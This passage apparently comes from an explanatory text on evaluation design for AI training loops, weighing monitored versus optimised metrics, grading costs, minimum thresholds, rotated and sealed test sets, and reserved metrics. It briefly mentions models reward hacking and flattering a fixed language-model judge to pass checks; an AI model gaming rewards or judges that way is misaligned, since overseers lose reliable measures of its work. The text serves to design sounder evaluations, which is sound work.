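A metric that never affects a decision isn't distorted by optimisation, but it doesn't improve the system either. The supervisor in *ANCHOR* made one model much more resistant to reward hacking because its criticism was fed back into the loop. If the criticism had only been logged, the model would have kept learning without it. When a metric is accurate and hard to fake, the main drawback of only watching it is that the loop doesn't use the information it provides.

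Watching a metric also takes computation that could have gone into more candidates. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for its larger model, and 12.7% of that, about $330,000, went on grading. That grading also supplied rewards, whereas an evaluation that the loop is not allowed to use is worth its cost only for the failures it detects.

If the metric reveals a serious problem late, the developers may have to discard the work. At $2.6 million a run, the 5.6 runs per pass in the alignment example would cost over $14 million. Rolling back a small loop costs less, but it still discards every good edit made after the harmful one, unless someone removes the harmful edit and retests the rest.

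Teams may also ignore a drop in an auxiliary metric. A rising target metric is a strong argument for continuing, and auxiliary metrics sometimes fall by chance, so a team can usually find an innocent explanation. The drop is harder to dismiss if the team has decided in advance which reading will trigger which response. This also limits leakage, because the response then depends on whether the metric crossed a threshold and not on everything the team saw in the log.

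### Compromises between watching and optimising

Several arrangements let a metric influence the loop while preserving some of its value as a check:

| Arrangement | What reaches the loop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum threshold | Whether the metric is below a floor | The loop can sacrifice everything above the floor |
| Rotated test sets | Full results, but only from retired sets | Each set is smaller |
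| Sealed final test | Nothing until the end | The result comes too late to save the run |
| Some metrics optimised, others reserved | Full results from the optimised metrics | Reserved metrics may share their errors |

Setting a floor for an omitted attribute can prevent most of the harm from omitting it. In the earlier example with two skills, where a² + b² cannot exceed 100 and the loop maximises only a, the goal a + b ended at 10. If the gate also requires b to be at least 6, the loop stops at a = 8 and b = 6, for a total of 14, close to the best possible total of 14.14. With a floor of 2, the total is only 11.8, so the floor has to reflect how much b matters. Once b reaches the floor, its reading stays there and can't be used as a further warning.

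A low floor also leaks little information. Suppose several versions are as good as the baseline and their readings have a standard error of one point. Rejecting those that read more than two points below the baseline raises the survivors' average reading by 0.06 points, compared with 0.8 points for rejecting every version that reads below it.

Rotating test sets limits how long the loop can adapt to the same tasks. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several test sets for a series of challenges and demoting the current one to a validation set after each round. The loop can then learn from the retired tasks. But dividing 5,000 tasks into five sets raises the standard error of an accuracy near 50% from 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points. The sets may also differ in difficulty, so the researcher should score the same version on both the old and the new set at each change. Rotation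 doesn't prevent tricks that work on every set, such as flattering a judge that stays the same.

A sealed final test gives the cleanest single measurement. If researchers store the intermediate versions, they can score them on the same test afterwards and find where a decline began. If they use those scores to choose which version to release, they need another unused test to evaluate it. A failed final test can also influence how a team designs the next run, so a team that plans several runs needs several sealed tests.

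Optimising some metrics while reserving others works best when the two groups measure the goal in different ways. For example, a loop could train against an automatic check for leaked answers and reserve expert review of complete programs. Training against one language-model judge and reserving another with a similar prompt would work poorly, as suggested by the decline of the untrained judges in the experiments by Wong and colleagues. AIDE² followed this pattern by selecting on private grades and reserving outside benchmarks for the final comparison.
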